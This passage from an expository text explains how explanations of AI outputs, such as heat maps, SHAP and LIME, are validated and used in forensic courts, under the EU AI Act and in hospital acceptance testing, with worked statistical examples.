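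Deepfake detectors pose a similar problem, because the most obvious flaw in a video may not be what the detector used. For *ExDDV*, Hondru, Hogea and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,400 real and fake videos and had people describe the visible flaws and click on their positions. They found that models had to be trained on both the descriptions and the clicks to describe and locate flaws well. The data set tests plausibility, meaning whether an explanation points to flaws that people can see. A detector that correctly relies on an invisible compression trace would do badly on this test. Visible flaws will also become less useful as fakes improve.

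Tsigos and colleagues tested faithfulness instead in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024). They altered the regions an explanation ranked highest in a fake image and measured how far the detector's accuracy fell. LIME performed best of the five methods they compared, but they used only one detector, so a laboratory would have to repeat the comparison on its own detector.

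*Explainable AI for Document Fraud Detection in Digital Forensics Using Patch-Aggregated SHAP* (Lee, Karabiyik and Rogers, 2026) applies SHAP to forged documents and pools its scores over patches. A patch can cover an altered date or signature, which an examiner can inspect under magnification. The examiner should fix the patch size in advance, just as groups of laboratory values should be fixed in advance.

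### Measured error rates or a readable model

Ypma, Ramos and Meuwly summed up one position in the title of their 2023 book chapter, *AI-based Forensic Evaluation in Court: The Desirability of Explanation and the Necessity of Validation*. On this view, a court most needs to know how well a method performs on material like that in the case. An explanation is welcome but can't replace evidence of that performance.

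Forensic scientists often express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio:

$$LR=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

In the camera case, $E$ is the tool's score for the disputed video, $H_1$ is the proposition that the accused's phone recorded it, and $H_2$ is the proposition that another phone of the same model did. Suppose 40% of test videos from the right phone score at about this level, but only 0.04% of videos from other phones do. The ratio is 1,000, so the score is 1,000 times more probable if the accused's phone recorded the video than if another phone of the same model did.

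A juror could easily take this to mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the accused's phone recorded the video. If 10,000 phones of that model were in the city and each was equally likely to be the source before the comparison, we would expect about four other phones to produce such a score. The probability that the accused's phone recorded the video would then be only about 9%. Other evidence, such as where he was that evening, may raise or lower that probability. The laboratory reports the ratio and leaves the other evidence to the court.

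The reliability of the ratio depends on the validation behind it. If the laboratory tests 300 videos from other phones and none reaches the score, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% limit is approximately three divided by the number of tests), and the ratio could be as low as 40. To bring the limit down to 0.04%, the laboratory needs about 7,500 tests in which no video reaches the score. If those videos come from only 30 phones, they provide less evidence, because a phone that produces one misleading score will probably produce another.

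The laboratory can also judge a whole set of likelihood ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{llr}=\frac12\Bigl[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i}\log_2\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\Bigr)+\frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j}\log_2(1+LR_j)\Bigr].$$

The first sum covers the $N_1$ tests in which the stated phone did record the video, and the second covers the $N_2$ tests in which it did not. A tool that always reports a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, scores 1 on this measure, and lower scores are better. A ratio of 1,000 adds almost nothing to the first sum but about 10 to the second. Confidently attributing a video to the wrong phone therefore raises the score far more than doing so cautiously.

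A laboratory should validate its tool on material like the evidence in the case. If it tested the tool on original phone footage, but a messaging app compressed the disputed video again, the measured error rate applies to a different kind of video. The laboratory should therefore send its test videos through the same app. Explanations can help find mismatches nobody thought of. For example, a saliency map might show that the tool responded to a logo the app had added.

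Garrett and Rudin start from the opposite position in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They argue that criminal courts should not accept black boxes on the assumption that they are more accurate, and that the government should carry a substantial burden of justifying any it uses. This applies Rudin's general case for interpretable models to trials, where the defence particularly needs them. Knowing that a model errs in 1 of 1,000 cases doesn't help a defendant show that his is one of them, but if he can follow the calculation, he may find a wrong setting or a false assumption.

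Their argument is strongest when the inputs have a clear meaning, as in a risk score. It can also apply to camera identification, even though nobody can read sensor noise by eye, because matching the PRNU pattern follows a fixed formula and an opposing expert can recompute every step with her own recordings from the same phone. The laboratory should therefore compare the network with PRNU matching on footage like the disputed video. If the network is no better, the laboratory has little reason to use it in evidence. If it is better only on heavily compressed footage, the laboratory should validate it on such footage and use it only there.

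The disagreement is mainly about whether good average accuracy can make up for a calculation that nobody can inspect. A heat map doesn't resolve this, because it provides neither an error rate nor a calculation that the defence can follow.

### The Daubert factors and Rule 702

American federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to reach the jury. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court gave them four factors to consider: whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Judges may also consider other factors. Kumho Tire (1999) extended their duty to technical expertise.

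Federal Rule of Evidence 702 builds on these decisions. Whoever offers the evidence must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, her opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she applied them reliably to the case.

If the examiner wants to present a heat map as well as the tool's attribution, the laboratory should be ready to defend each separately.

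| Factor | Camera-identification tool | Heat map for one attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run it on videos from known cameras | Plant a known trace and see whether the map finds it |
| Peer review | May cover the published network but not the installed version | May cover the general method but not its use on sensor traces |
| Error rate | How often it names the wrong camera on footage like the disputed video | How often it misses a planted trace or highlights one the tool ignores |
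| General acceptance | Easier to show for PRNU matching than for a new network | Hard to show, because explanation methods often disagree |

A judge may admit the tool's result without an explanation map. If the examiner presents one anyway, the other side has a second method to challenge.

### What courts have asked to see

Three well-known American cases show what courts have asked for when a defendant challenged software. None of them concerned SHAP or LIME.

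In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of TrueAllele to disclose its source code to the defence. TrueAllele calculates likelihood ratios for samples that contain DNA from several people. A protective order restricted how the defence could use the code, to safeguard the developer's trade secrets. Afroze points out that courts in Pennsylvania in 2012 and California in 2015 had refused to order disclosure. A laboratory can't predict which approach a court will take, so it should secure the right to disclose the code when it buys the software.

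United States v. Gissantaner (2021) concerned STRmix, a competing DNA program. The trial court had excluded its result, but the federal appeals court reversed, finding the software reliable enough to admit as evidence. Afroze criticises the court for not requiring separate error rates for complex samples, for different numbers of contributors or for demographic groups. Overall rates can hide large differences. If a camera tool is wrong on 1% of 900 original videos and 20% of 100 recompressed ones, its overall error rate is 2.9%, but the relevant rate for a defendant accused based on a recompressed video is 20%.

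State v. Loomis (2016) concerned COMPAS, the proprietary tool that forecasts re-arrest. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use its score in sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence, the defendant had received the score with a general description of the tool, and he could challenge it through an expert. The court also required such scores to come with written warnings about the tool's limitations. Afroze replies that a score can influence a judge who doesn't treat it as decisive, that a general description doesn't let anyone contest a score, and that most defendants can't afford a machine-learning expert.

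A heat map could leave a defendant in much the same position as that general description did. He would see that the tool responded to the upper left of the frame, but to check whether that response was justified, he would need the tool, the reference footage and someone qualified to use them.

National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the most capable forensic tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to disclose how they work. A hearing on reliability may require the tools' error rates, the composition of their training data and their validation studies. If a vendor refuses to release these, the laboratory can still use the tool to sort files, but it risks having the evidence excluded in court.

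Judges have also handled some deepfake disputes without relying on a detector. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, in which a California court noticed robotic expressions and mouth movements that didn't match the words. The court dismissed the case, but it also had suspicions about other exhibits and lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them. In a Canadian case, R. v. Flett, the accused claimed that videos of them with a handgun were fake. The court rejected the claim, partly because witnesses confirmed that the people in the videos looked as the accused had when arrested. A court can weigh such surrounding facts more easily than a heat map, but they won't be available for every video.

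### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. For example, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, according to a forthcoming article by Bellin, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

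The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to close the gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to such output. The committee revised the text after a public comment period that ended in February 2026. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, and the draft note gives convincing validation tests as an example. The party offering the evidence would also have to give reasonable notice.

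In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for new comments until technology experts had examined it. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some critics feared the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, while others said it was too narrow because it didn't address deepfakes. Some also worried that the cost of experts would favour the richer side. The Justice Department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. But civil and criminal litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

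Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the proposed rule could take effect for more than three years. At the committee's meeting on 15 October 2026, the invited experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes the committee as apparently split. By 3 November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). An examiner who testifies in an American federal court therefore still has to satisfy Rule 702.

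The committee's draft note has no legal force, but it is a useful guide to what a judge might ask. It lists questions about whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system. Other questions cover what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

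The note's position on explanation is close to that of Ypma, Ramos and Meuwly. Under the note, a judge should usually find that a system's reliability has not been established if nobody can explain how it reached its result. But an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. A thorough validation study would therefore help a laboratory more under this draft than a heat map would.

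The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under that rule, a party who alleges that a video is fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic. A deepfake detector's result might serve as evidence of fabrication, and the laboratory that produced the result would then have to defend the detector's false alarm rate on genuine videos.

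### Letting the other side repeat the analysis

Physical evidence has a documented chain of custody from the crime scene to the courtroom. Afroze points out that AI evidence typically has none, although choices about data cleaning, model version or thresholds can determine the outcome. The laboratory may also have run a different version from the one researchers validated.

For camera identification, the record should begin with the original file and its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It should also cover every conversion of the video, the reference footage from the accused's phone, the versions of the model and the explanation software, all settings and the random seed. Preserving the whole system as one software package is safer than listing its parts, because a vendor may withdraw an old version before the trial.

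Even with the same seed, two computers can give slightly different numbers because they round and order calculations differently. The laboratory should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. It might require that both runs identify the same camera, that their likelihood ratios be within 1% of each other, and that their heat maps have a rank correlation of at least 0.99.

Reproducing one map doesn't show that the map is stable. A map with 5,000 masks takes 25 seconds at 5 milliseconds per evaluation, so the examiner can compute it with 20 different seeds in a little over eight minutes. Suppose the brightest region lies in the upper left for 11 seeds and elsewhere for the other nine. The examiner should submit either all 20 maps or none, because submitting only one of the 11 would present a result that depends on the random seed as a finding.

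The opposing party also needs a way to run the tool. The draft note on Rule 707 mentions research licences as one form of access. A licence is of little use if it forbids publishing test results or costs more than the defence can pay. The laboratory could instead let an opposing expert run the preserved package on its premises, using videos the expert brings.

Disclosing how a forensic tool works can help people evade it. *XAI-CF* (Alam and Altiparmak, 2024) counts the accused, perpetrators and victims among the audiences for explanations in digital forensics, and warns that some of them could use what they learn to defeat the tools. A protective order like the one in Pickett lets a defence expert examine the tool's details without making them public.

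If the examiner uses a language model, the laboratory should keep every prompt and reply, since the other side may ask for them. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a federal case, Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, in which a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts as part of her methodology. That order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In a Texas case, an expert for 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition without a court order, including a request to show how the company was "0% at fault". Proposed rules in Ontario would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

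### Heat maps in front of examiners and jurors

A heat map could influence an examiner before it reaches a jury. If she sees that the tool named the accused's phone and highlighted one corner of the frame, she may look for a matching trace there and pay less attention to the rest. She should therefore finish her own comparison and write down her conclusion before she opens the tool's result. If she changes her mind afterwards, the record will show when and why.

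Jurors can't check sensor noise, so they may judge a map by how scientific it looks. Research on brain scans suggests this danger is real but easy to overstate. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that readers found the reasoning in articles about the brain more convincing when a brain image accompanied the text. Michael and colleagues repeated the test in ten experiments in 2013 and found little or no effect. In *Neuroimages as Evidence in a Mens Rea Defense* (2011), Schweitzer and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,476 people eligible for jury service and found that brain images had no measurable effect on verdicts beyond that of the spoken neuroscience evidence.

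Those results may not apply to heat maps, because a brain scan illustrates an expert's claim about a person, while a heat map seems to reveal why the tool reached a particular result. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, seeing an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate.

A direct test would give mock jurors a case in which the tool has named the wrong camera. One group would see only the tool's result and its error rate, another would also see the real heat map, and a third would see a map from a network with random weights. Detecting a rise in wrong verdicts from 40% to 50% would take about 385 people per group if each person judges one case. If the real and random maps increase wrong verdicts by the same amount, people are being persuaded by the presence of a map, regardless of what it shows.

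Without such evidence, the examiner can leave the map out of her presentation to the jury and make it available to the opposing expert. If the court wants to see it, she should also show the maps for several cameras that the tool rejected. Jurors who see the same bright corner in every map will understand that it doesn't single out the accused's phone. In American federal courts, the other side can also ask the judge to exclude the map under Rule 403, which allows this if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the map's value as evidence.

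Judges and jurors also have difficulty deciding whether a video is genuine. The evidence rules are based on the assumption that people can tell real media from synthetic media, or can at least recognise when they can't. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier question that assumption in a forthcoming article, introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). People who can't judge a video also have little basis for judging a deepfake detector's heat map of it.

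### Forensic quality standards

ISO completed ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, in 2025. Its five parts cover vocabulary, the handling of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The interpretation part supports the likelihood-ratio approach, in which the examiner considers how probable her findings would be under competing propositions. In the camera case, she has to ask how often the tool would give such a score to a video from another phone. A heat map can't show how often that would happen, but it can show that the tool responded to a logo and that the score is therefore not evidence of which phone recorded the video.

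In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. The code requires a laboratory to set out what a method's users need, fix acceptance criteria before testing, and document the validation. It applies to a defined list of forensic activities, so a laboratory has to check whether its work with camera-identification tools is on the list. A court may take a breach of the code into account when deciding a question to which the breach is relevant.

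The same approach suits an explanation. Before testing, the laboratory could require its map to highlight a planted trace in at least 95 of 100 videos, and to highlight the same place in no more than 5 of 100 videos without the trace. If the map fails, the examiner should not offer it as the reason for the tool's attribution, but she can still testify about the attribution if the tool has passed its own validation.

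## General legal duties, technical standards and the decision to release

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a counterpart to the forensic rule that a laboratory must fix its acceptance criteria before testing. The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. In the X-ray case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

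The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside check before sale. Most diagnostic software qualifies this way. A system is normally also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement.

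### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the instructions for use to include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may lower that accuracy and the risks of foreseeable misuse. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output.

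A vendor can therefore argue that it has no duty to provide a heat map. Interpreting an output is different from finding out how the model computed it. If the classifier estimates an 80% probability of pneumonia, and the instructions state that 79 of 100 test patients with such an estimate had pneumonia, the radiologist knows how much weight to give the estimate, even though she doesn't know which pixels produced it.

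Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account. A hospital should ask for evidence if a vendor presents its heat map as the safeguard against automation bias, because heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased model in Jabbour's trial. Since July 2026, the Act has required measures that support AI literacy among staff, but no specific level of it.

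Neither article names LIME, SHAP, heat maps or any other explanation method. The closest thing to a pass mark is in Article 9, which requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set themselves beforehand and that suit the intended purpose.

### Who can demand an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the person operating the system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure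 and the main elements of the decision.

A SHAP chart covers little of this. For example, a rejected loan applicant needs to know whether a clerk reviewed the score and whether the bank refused her because of missed payments. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the information must enable people to challenge the decision. Günther and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can't just invent an explanation and that someone should, at least in principle, be able to verify or contest it. Their doubts about post hoc methods under Article 86 matter most if a deployer offers such a method's output as the whole explanation.

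The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a legal opinion published by AlgoSoc, this mainly means the General Data Protection Regulation, whose rules on automated decisions already support a right to explanation. In a 2025 case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court didn't prescribe how to compute one.

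Most medical devices fall outside Article 86 because they are high-risk through Annex I. The pneumonia patient therefore has no right to an explanation under this article, although national rules on informed consent may give him one. Article 86 could still apply if the classifier also serves a purpose listed in Annex III. These purposes include the triage of emergency patients, so a classifier that decides which of them a doctor sees first might qualify.

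Vehicles also fall outside Article 86, and Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to them directly, because the Act leaves such requirements to vehicle approval rules. It is less clear whether Article 86 covers forensic tools. Afroze places forensic AI under the Annex III headings for biometrics, law enforcement and justice, and the law enforcement heading includes tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence. But Article 86 covers only decisions that the deployer takes. Police who use the camera-identification tool and arrest someone because of its result are the deployer and have taken the decision. A laboratory that reports the result has not taken such a decision, even if a court then convicts.

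The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, provided that they don't profile people. A vendor might claim this exemption for a tool that sorts seized images, but the claim deserves scrutiny because the tool could miss an image that clears the accused. A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

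### Dates and medical devices after the 2026 Omnibus

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, with an extra year for high-risk products under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products.

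| System | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier | From 2 August 2028, possibly with limits | No, unless it also has an Annex III purpose |
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Not directly | No |
| Camera-identification tool for the police | From 2 December 2027, if Annex III covers it | Only for decisions by the deployer |

Papers written before July 2026 give the old date. Afroze wrote in May that August 2026 was the operative deadline because the EU had not yet adopted any amendment.

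It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. Deployers of Annex III systems would be safer preparing for requests now.

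Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, so the Act applies alongside medical device law, whereas machinery moved to Section B, where sector rules take over. But besides changing the date for medical devices, the Omnibus added Article 2(13), which allows the European Commission to limit many of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where a product's own law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. Until it does, device makers can't be sure how much of Articles 13 and 14 will apply to them.

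The hospital may also buy a system that doesn't have to meet the new duties. If the vendor lawfully sold the first unit of a model before the starting date, it can keep selling identical units without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital that buys a classifier in 2027 should therefore require the Article 13 information in the contract.

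### What the technical standards contain

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is the international document that deals most directly with explainability. It describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods may serve those aims at each stage of a system's life. As a technical specification, it ranks below a full international standard. It offers guidance but sets no minimum score for faithfulness or stability.

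NIST IR 8312, a 2021 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out four principles. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, users should be able to understand those explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its outputs, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The report treats the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a heat map that correctly shows the pneumonia classifier using the scanner's marker accurately explains a poor decision. The principles are voluntary and set no thresholds.

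IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets requirements that a product can fail. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses. For users, the lower levels concern manuals and training material. Higher levels require the system to explain on request what it has just done and, at a further level, what it would do in another situation. The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of behaviour, but it sets no maximum error rate for explanations. An assessor can easily confirm that a car answers the question "why did you stop?", but confirming that the answer is true is much harder.

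The European standards for the AI Act matter more legally, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. The most relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Delays to these standards were one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. Until a standard's reference is published, a number in its draft is not a legal limit, and a vendor that claims to follow the draft should specify which version.

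### Fixing the tests beforehand

Neither the Act nor the published standards set a pass mark for an explanation, so the hospital needs its own acceptance record. The hospital should record the claim, the test cases and the thresholds before anyone computes a result. Otherwise, people will be tempted to choose thresholds that the product meets.

For the pneumonia classifier, the claim could be that the hottest region of the map is one that the classifier's estimate depends on. This claim does not cover where the disease is, so the hospital would need other tests before anyone used the map to locate disease.

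The test cases are 200 films from 200 adult patients, 120 from the fixed scanner and 80 from the portable one. The vendor shouldn't receive these films, because it could adjust its method to suit them.

A threshold should reflect the harm it permits. With 10,000 films a year, a 5% limit on unstable maps would allow 500 a year, and the hospital has to decide whether it can tolerate that many. It also has to name the subgroups in advance, because if it looked at 20 separate subgroups that were all exactly at the limit, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent breach.

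Someone outside the development team then has to repeat the tests. This person should receive the films, the model and the written test definitions, but not the first team's results or scripts, because reusing a script would repeat any mistakes in it. Random masks will produce slightly different counts in the two runs, so the record should require only that the verdicts match.

### An acceptance record for the chest X-ray classifier

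The next table shows the main part of the record, with illustrative thresholds and invented results. The maps come from a random-mask method with 5,000 masks. A map counts as unstable if its hottest region overlaps by less than 0.5 with that of a second map made with new masks.

| Test | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map highlights a planted marker that a retrained copy uses | At least 90% | 190 of 200 (95%) | 91.0–97.3% | Met |
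| Map highlights the marker for a copy that ignores it | At most 10% | 8 of 200 (4%) | 2.0–7.7% | Met |
| Blurring the hottest region changes the estimate more than blurring a random region of equal size | At least 80% | 174 of 200 (87%) | 81.6–91.0% | Met |
| Unstable maps, all films | At most 5% | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3.5–10.2% | Undecided |
| Unstable maps, fixed scanner | At most 5% | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 0.9–7.1% | Undecided |
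| Unstable maps, portable scanner | At most 5% | 9 of 80 (11%) | 6.0–20.0% | Breached |
| Reader study against the estimate alone | More correct decisions | Not yet run | | |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

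A test counts as met only if the whole interval is on the right side of the limit. The 12 unstable maps (6%) give an interval that includes the 5% limit, so reporting either a pass or a failure would claim more than the hospital has shown.

The results for each scanner are more informative. On the portable scanner, even the lower end of the interval is above the 5% limit, so the maps have breached it there. The fixed scanner's rate of 2.5% is below the limit, but 120 films are too few to confirm that the true rate is also below it.

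The hospital has also agreed that an undecided test counts as not met. It therefore doesn't show the maps to radiologists and postpones the expensive reader study until the maps pass the other tests. An analyst may already use the maps to look for faults, because she confirms each fault by experiment. A colleague from another department repeats the stability test and finds 14 unstable maps out of 200, which leads to the same verdict.

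### Resolving an undecided result

With 200 cases and a limit of 5%, three failures or fewer show that the method meets the limit, and 17 or more show a breach. Any number from 4 to 16 is inconclusive. A method with a true failure rate of 3% has only about a 15% chance of passing this test. The hospital should therefore calculate the sample size in advance, as it would for a reader study. It would need about 460 cases to show that the limit was met if the observed rate were 3%, and more than 1,800 to show a breach if the rate stayed at 6%.

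Suppose the vendor increases the number of masks to 20,000, which should roughly halve the sampling error, and the hospital tests the changed method on 500 new films. If 15 maps are unstable, the rate is 3%, with an interval of 1.8% to 4.9%, and the limit is met. The hospital can assess these films on their own because the method has changed. If the vendor had changed nothing, the hospital would have to include the first 200 films, giving 27 failures in 700 cases and an interval reaching up to 5.6%, and the result would still be undecided.

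The portable films have to pass separately. If 200 of the 500 new films came from the portable scanner, no more than three of those 200 could fail. The record should also limit the number of retests, since a poor method will eventually pass by luck if the hospital keeps retesting it.

### Forbidden uses and withheld explanations

A list of forbidden uses prevents people from interpreting the map in ways nobody has tested. In this case, radiologists may not use it to locate a nodule, measure an infection or justify a diagnosis in the patient's record. They also may not use it to rule out disease, because a cool area on the map doesn't mean the area is healthy.

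The hospital should compare this list with the vendor's advertising. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes what the vendor claims in sales material as well as in the instructions. If the vendor claims in a brochure that the map "shows where the disease is", locating disease is part of the intended purpose, and the vendor should supply evidence that the map can do it. If the vendor makes no such claim but can expect radiologists to use the map that way, the instructions have to cover the resulting risks as foreseeable misuse.

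Even if the maps later pass every test, the software should withhold some of them. For example, it could withhold a map when the film comes from a scanner that hasn't passed testing, when the patient is a child but the tests covered only adults, or when the two maps of the same film disagree. The last check doubles the computation. If 3% of maps failed it, about 300 of the hospital's 10,000 films a year would be shown without a map.

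A missing map can mislead radiologists into thinking that the classifier is unsure or that the film looks unusual, when the map is missing only because two random samples gave different results. The screen should give the actual reason, and the reader study should include films without maps to find out how radiologists respond to them.

### Monitoring after release

The hospital should rerun the reference cases whenever the classifier, the explanation software, the image compression or the scanner's settings change. Each of the last three can alter a map even if the classifier stays the same. If a map takes 50 seconds, two maps for each of the 200 films take under six hours, so the test can run overnight. The AI Act requires the vendor's instructions to describe any changes the vendor had planned at the time of the first assessment, which helps the hospital schedule these tests.

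The hospital can compare old and new maps in pairs because the films are the same each time. Suppose the hottest region was outside the lungs on 8 films before an update and on 22 afterwards, having moved out of the lungs on 16 films and into them on 2. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.1% of the time. The classifier's accuracy may not have changed, but an analyst should blur those regions and find out what the new version uses.

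A fixed set can't reveal problems with patients or equipment that it doesn't include. The hospital should keep the original 200 films for comparison and test a fresh sample of recent films alongside them, perhaps every three months.

It should also record how often radiologists override the classifier. The total can hide a serious change, as in this invented example with 1,000 confirmed diagnoses in each quarter.

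| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 24 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Right outputs overridden | 26 of 960 | 36 of 960 |
| All overrides | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |

The override rate is 5% in both quarters, but the radiologists caught 60% of the wrong outputs in the first and 35% in the second. They may have become less careful, or the classifier's new mistakes may be harder to notice. To distinguish these explanations, the hospital could ask another group of radiologists to read the missed films without the AI. Many patients never get a confirmed diagnosis, so a second radiologist should also read a random sample of films without seeing the classifier's estimate.

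The AI Act also requires monitoring. According to Afroze, providers must have a plan for analysing performance after sale, and deployers must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish guidance on the provider's plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Most incident reports for medical devices will still fall under medical device law.

### When to withdraw an explanation

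The acceptance record should state when the map is to be switched off and who may do so. The hospital could switch it off if a rerun breaches the stability limit, if an update goes live before the tests are finished, or if radiologists override fewer than half of the wrong outputs in a quarter. A low override rate doesn't prove that the map is the cause, but switching it off for some weeks or wards would let the hospital compare override rates with and without it.

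If an analyst confirms that the classifier relies on the scanner's marker, the map has correctly shown a fault in the classifier. Removing only the map would hide that fault. The hospital should stop using the estimates for portable films and inform the vendor. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers where applicable.

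A hospital that withdraws a misleading map should also look for patients whose treatment depended on it. A vehicle programme should reopen fault investigations that engineers closed because of a misleading explanation, and a forensic laboratory should inform both sides in every affected case. To find these past decisions, each organisation needs a record of who saw which explanation, when they saw it and which version produced it.

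The Act's minimum storage periods may be too short for this. Providers have to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for automatic logs is generally six months, and a negligence claim or criminal appeal can easily come after that. The hospital should therefore keep each displayed map with the patient's record and get the vendor to agree to keep every version of the model that produced one.
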